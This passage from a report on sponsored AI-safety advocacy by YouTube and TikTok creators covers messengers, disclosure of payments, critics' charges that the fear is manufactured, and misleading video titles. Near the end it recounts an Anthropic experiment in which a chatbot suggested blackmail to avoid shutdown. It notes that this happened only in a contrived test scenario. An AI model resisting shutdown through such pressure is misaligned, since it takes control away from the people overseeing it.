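| People over 65 | No dedicated effort found | None found |

The Future of Life Institute asked grant applicants for measurable signs of success, so it may have figures that it hasn't published. Collecting more would cost very little. TikTok and YouTube already show creators the age, sex and country of their viewers, and funders could require creators to share this data as a condition of a grant. They could also ask creators to post a one-question poll about how much their followers had heard about AI risk.

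The gap for older people stands out because messages about jobs and children did well with them. A sponsor who wanted to reach people over 65 might do better with local television, a gardening channel or a church newsletter, none of which would require anyone to move to San Francisco.

How advocates recruit also affects which creators they find. The Berkeley camp's application form included a deliberately obscene question about a cow, partly so that people who would be shocked by the other participants could "filter themselves out". This probably worked, but it would also have excluded creators such as a Baptist grandmother with a large Facebook following.

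### Whether the usual messengers put people off

Some advocates think the problem is who delivers the warning. On this view, a woman who sees only male programmers worrying about AI may conclude that people like her don't need to worry. Transformer described the crowd at a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. CJ the X, an adviser to the Berkeley camp, said people distrust those who warn about AI partly because the people giving the warnings use it more than anyone else.

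Rethink Priorities, a research group, replied that its surveys of Americans about AI had found women more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation, and more inclined to expect harm. One might expect the opposite if male messengers were putting women off.

That is a good answer to the claim that women have been turned against AI safety, but the choice of messenger could still matter. Women may worry about AI because of their jobs or their children, without having heard any of these messengers, and might support a pause even more if someone like Oganah explained it. The messenger could also affect who joins in, since a woman who supports a pause in a survey may still stay away from a protest where she expects to know nobody. Becca, an opera singer at the Berkeley camp, said she felt "the ick" at a protest against the AI race and thought it made the movement easy to mock.

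People's stated reasons for disagreeing give little support to the theory that the messenger is the problem. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports why people rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Distrust of the people giving the warning was not among the main themes. However, respondents were judging one sentence, and they might react differently to a stranger talking for ten minutes. The answers are also from 2023, and some people who said AI was not a threat yet may think differently after this year's incidents.

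Rethink Priorities pointed out that an experiment on messengers would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have a programmer, a nurse, a pastor and a truck driver read the same script, and show each version to a random quarter of the sample. This would test how viewers respond to a type of person, but not the effect of trust built up over years of watching somebody, which is most of what a sponsor hopes to benefit from. To measure that, a creator would have to send the video to a random half of their mailing list and survey both halves later.

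*Messages, frames and messengers* proposes training people the public already trusts, such as doctors and religious leaders, to reach sceptical adults who aren't looking for information. Its model is Climate Outreach, a British charity that groups the public by values, works out whom each group trusts and gives free advice. The paper could find nobody doing this for AI safety and expected only modest changes in opinion. A doctor has far fewer listeners than Hank Green, but some of them may be people who would never watch *SciShow*.

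### Who pays and who writes the script

The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support. Disclosure may make a video less persuasive, since people argue back more when they notice that someone is trying to change their minds. But viewers who later discover a hidden payment have good reason to distrust both the creator and the cause.

Many creators will hide a payment if the client lets them. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports a sting in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm election candidates without disclosing the payment. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (2026) reports that YouTube creators still fail to disclose links that earn them a commission, despite US Federal Trade Commission guidelines.

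The AI industry's supporters also use influencers, apparently with less disclosure. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reported the same campaigns. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which is not neutral and was due to host one of the Frame fellows. Its findings are a reason for safety groups to be stricter about disclosure than their opponents, because they can't fairly object to hidden payments if they make them too.

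Someone does seem to have tried this on the safety side. In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that an agency had offered her a lot of money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. In her account, reported in 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), the script already specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused. The agency would not name its client, so nobody can tie the offer to a particular safety organisation.

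Even when a sponsorship is labelled honestly, viewers can't tell from the label who chose the words. Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video* explains that one of the channel's writers worked on the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, and revised it repeatedly after ControlAI's comments. Rational Animations already agreed with the message, and it published these details. If a sponsor had that much influence over a general science channel's video, the result would be closer to an advertisement, and viewers would need to know about the sponsor's influence as well as who had paid.

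Hank Green doesn't fully believe the warning that ControlAI paid to put on *SciShow*. "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us,'" he told The Philadelphia Inquirer, though he added that he takes all sides seriously and that the technology is very weird. He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A presenter can fairly explain an argument without accepting it, as teachers often do. The episode becomes misleading if viewers think Green himself is alarmed, but he could prevent that by stating his own view in one sentence. This might also help with sceptical viewers, by showing them that someone who shares their doubts still thought the argument worth 20 minutes.

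Creators can also lose their audience's trust for reasons unrelated to the group paying them. Scientific American reports that Green apologised to his audience after admitting that he had relied heavily on ChatGPT while researching scripts. The complaint had nothing to do with ControlAI, but a group that relies on a few famous presenters is affected when one of them loses credibility.

### The accusation of manufactured fear

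David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen called the movement behind the Berkeley camp a grift fuelled by "unaccountable dark money". Such critics can point to Protect What's Human, whose recruitment page for creators, according to the Chinese article, asked for construction workers, teachers, musicians, veterans and ordinary hard-working families. A teacher who takes the money may be completely sincere, but the campaign still chooses which people appear to represent the public.

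Participants in the Berkeley camp were mostly unbothered by the charge of manufacturing a grassroots movement. One agreed that the technical definition fit. Another said artists have always needed someone's money and people still decide for themselves whom to like.

A better defence is that widespread concern about AI came before the paid videos, so they can't have caused it. In Pew's surveys, 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, two years before the Future of Life Institute launched its accelerator. But the videos could have contributed to the more recent rise in the number of people who think of extinction, which is what their funders hoped for.

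The organisers of the Berkeley camp also said that fellows were free to argue against worrying about extinction. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and saw none that did so. This could have happened without anyone ordering it, because people who live for a month with generous hosts tend to start agreeing with them. The organisers admitted that they found this hard to avoid.

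Another critic, the blogger at fromjason.xyz, thinks talk of extinction helps big AI companies get rules that would shut out open-source rivals. This criticism doesn't fit ControlAI very well, because ControlAI wants to restrict the superintelligence those companies are trying to build, and political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI are fighting the safety movement. The criticism is harder to dismiss for the movement as a whole, since two of the movement's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates were trying to help the companies but saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the industry.

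The most serious accusation is that frightening people leads to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and one of the company's executives blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer replied that decades of dire climate warnings had not led to similar attacks on oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. One attack can't settle the matter, but in earlier experiments dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical action. A sponsor therefore has good reason to require that a frightening video also show a peaceful way to respond.

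### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Drew Spartz of Species made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

The new title probably helped a lot, though YouTube might have started recommending the video more widely anyway. Spartz could have tested this by showing each title to a random half of viewers during the same week.

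The word "murder" had some basis in the paper, but a title is too short to explain the conditions of the experiment. 虎嗅网 points out that the widely repeated 96% blackmail figure came from a scenario in which researchers had deliberately closed off the acceptable ways out, and that nobody had observed such blackmail in real use. Short videos and headlines left out both facts. The experiment was still worth knowing about, because it showed what a model might do when it had no acceptable option, and this year's incidents have made such tests look less artificial. But a viewer who thinks a chatbot has already killed someone has been misinformed, even if their fear is reasonable.

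Far more people see a title in a feed than click on it, so most get the message "murder" without the qualifications. This weakens the case some advocates make for exaggeration as a first step. They think people have to feel frightened before they will sit through the qualifications, and that the AI safety community wasted a good slogan, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by hedging it.

A video can be accurate without being dull. A LessWrong commenter on *The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all*, another video about AI risk, found surprisingly few plain errors and thought it got the basics right, but objected to several misleading claims and to how clearly it pushed viewers towards one conclusion. Sponsors could pay someone like this commenter to check the script and title before release. They could also require creators to ask before changing the title afterwards, which would have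 been awkward for Spartz but would be very little trouble for a sponsor.
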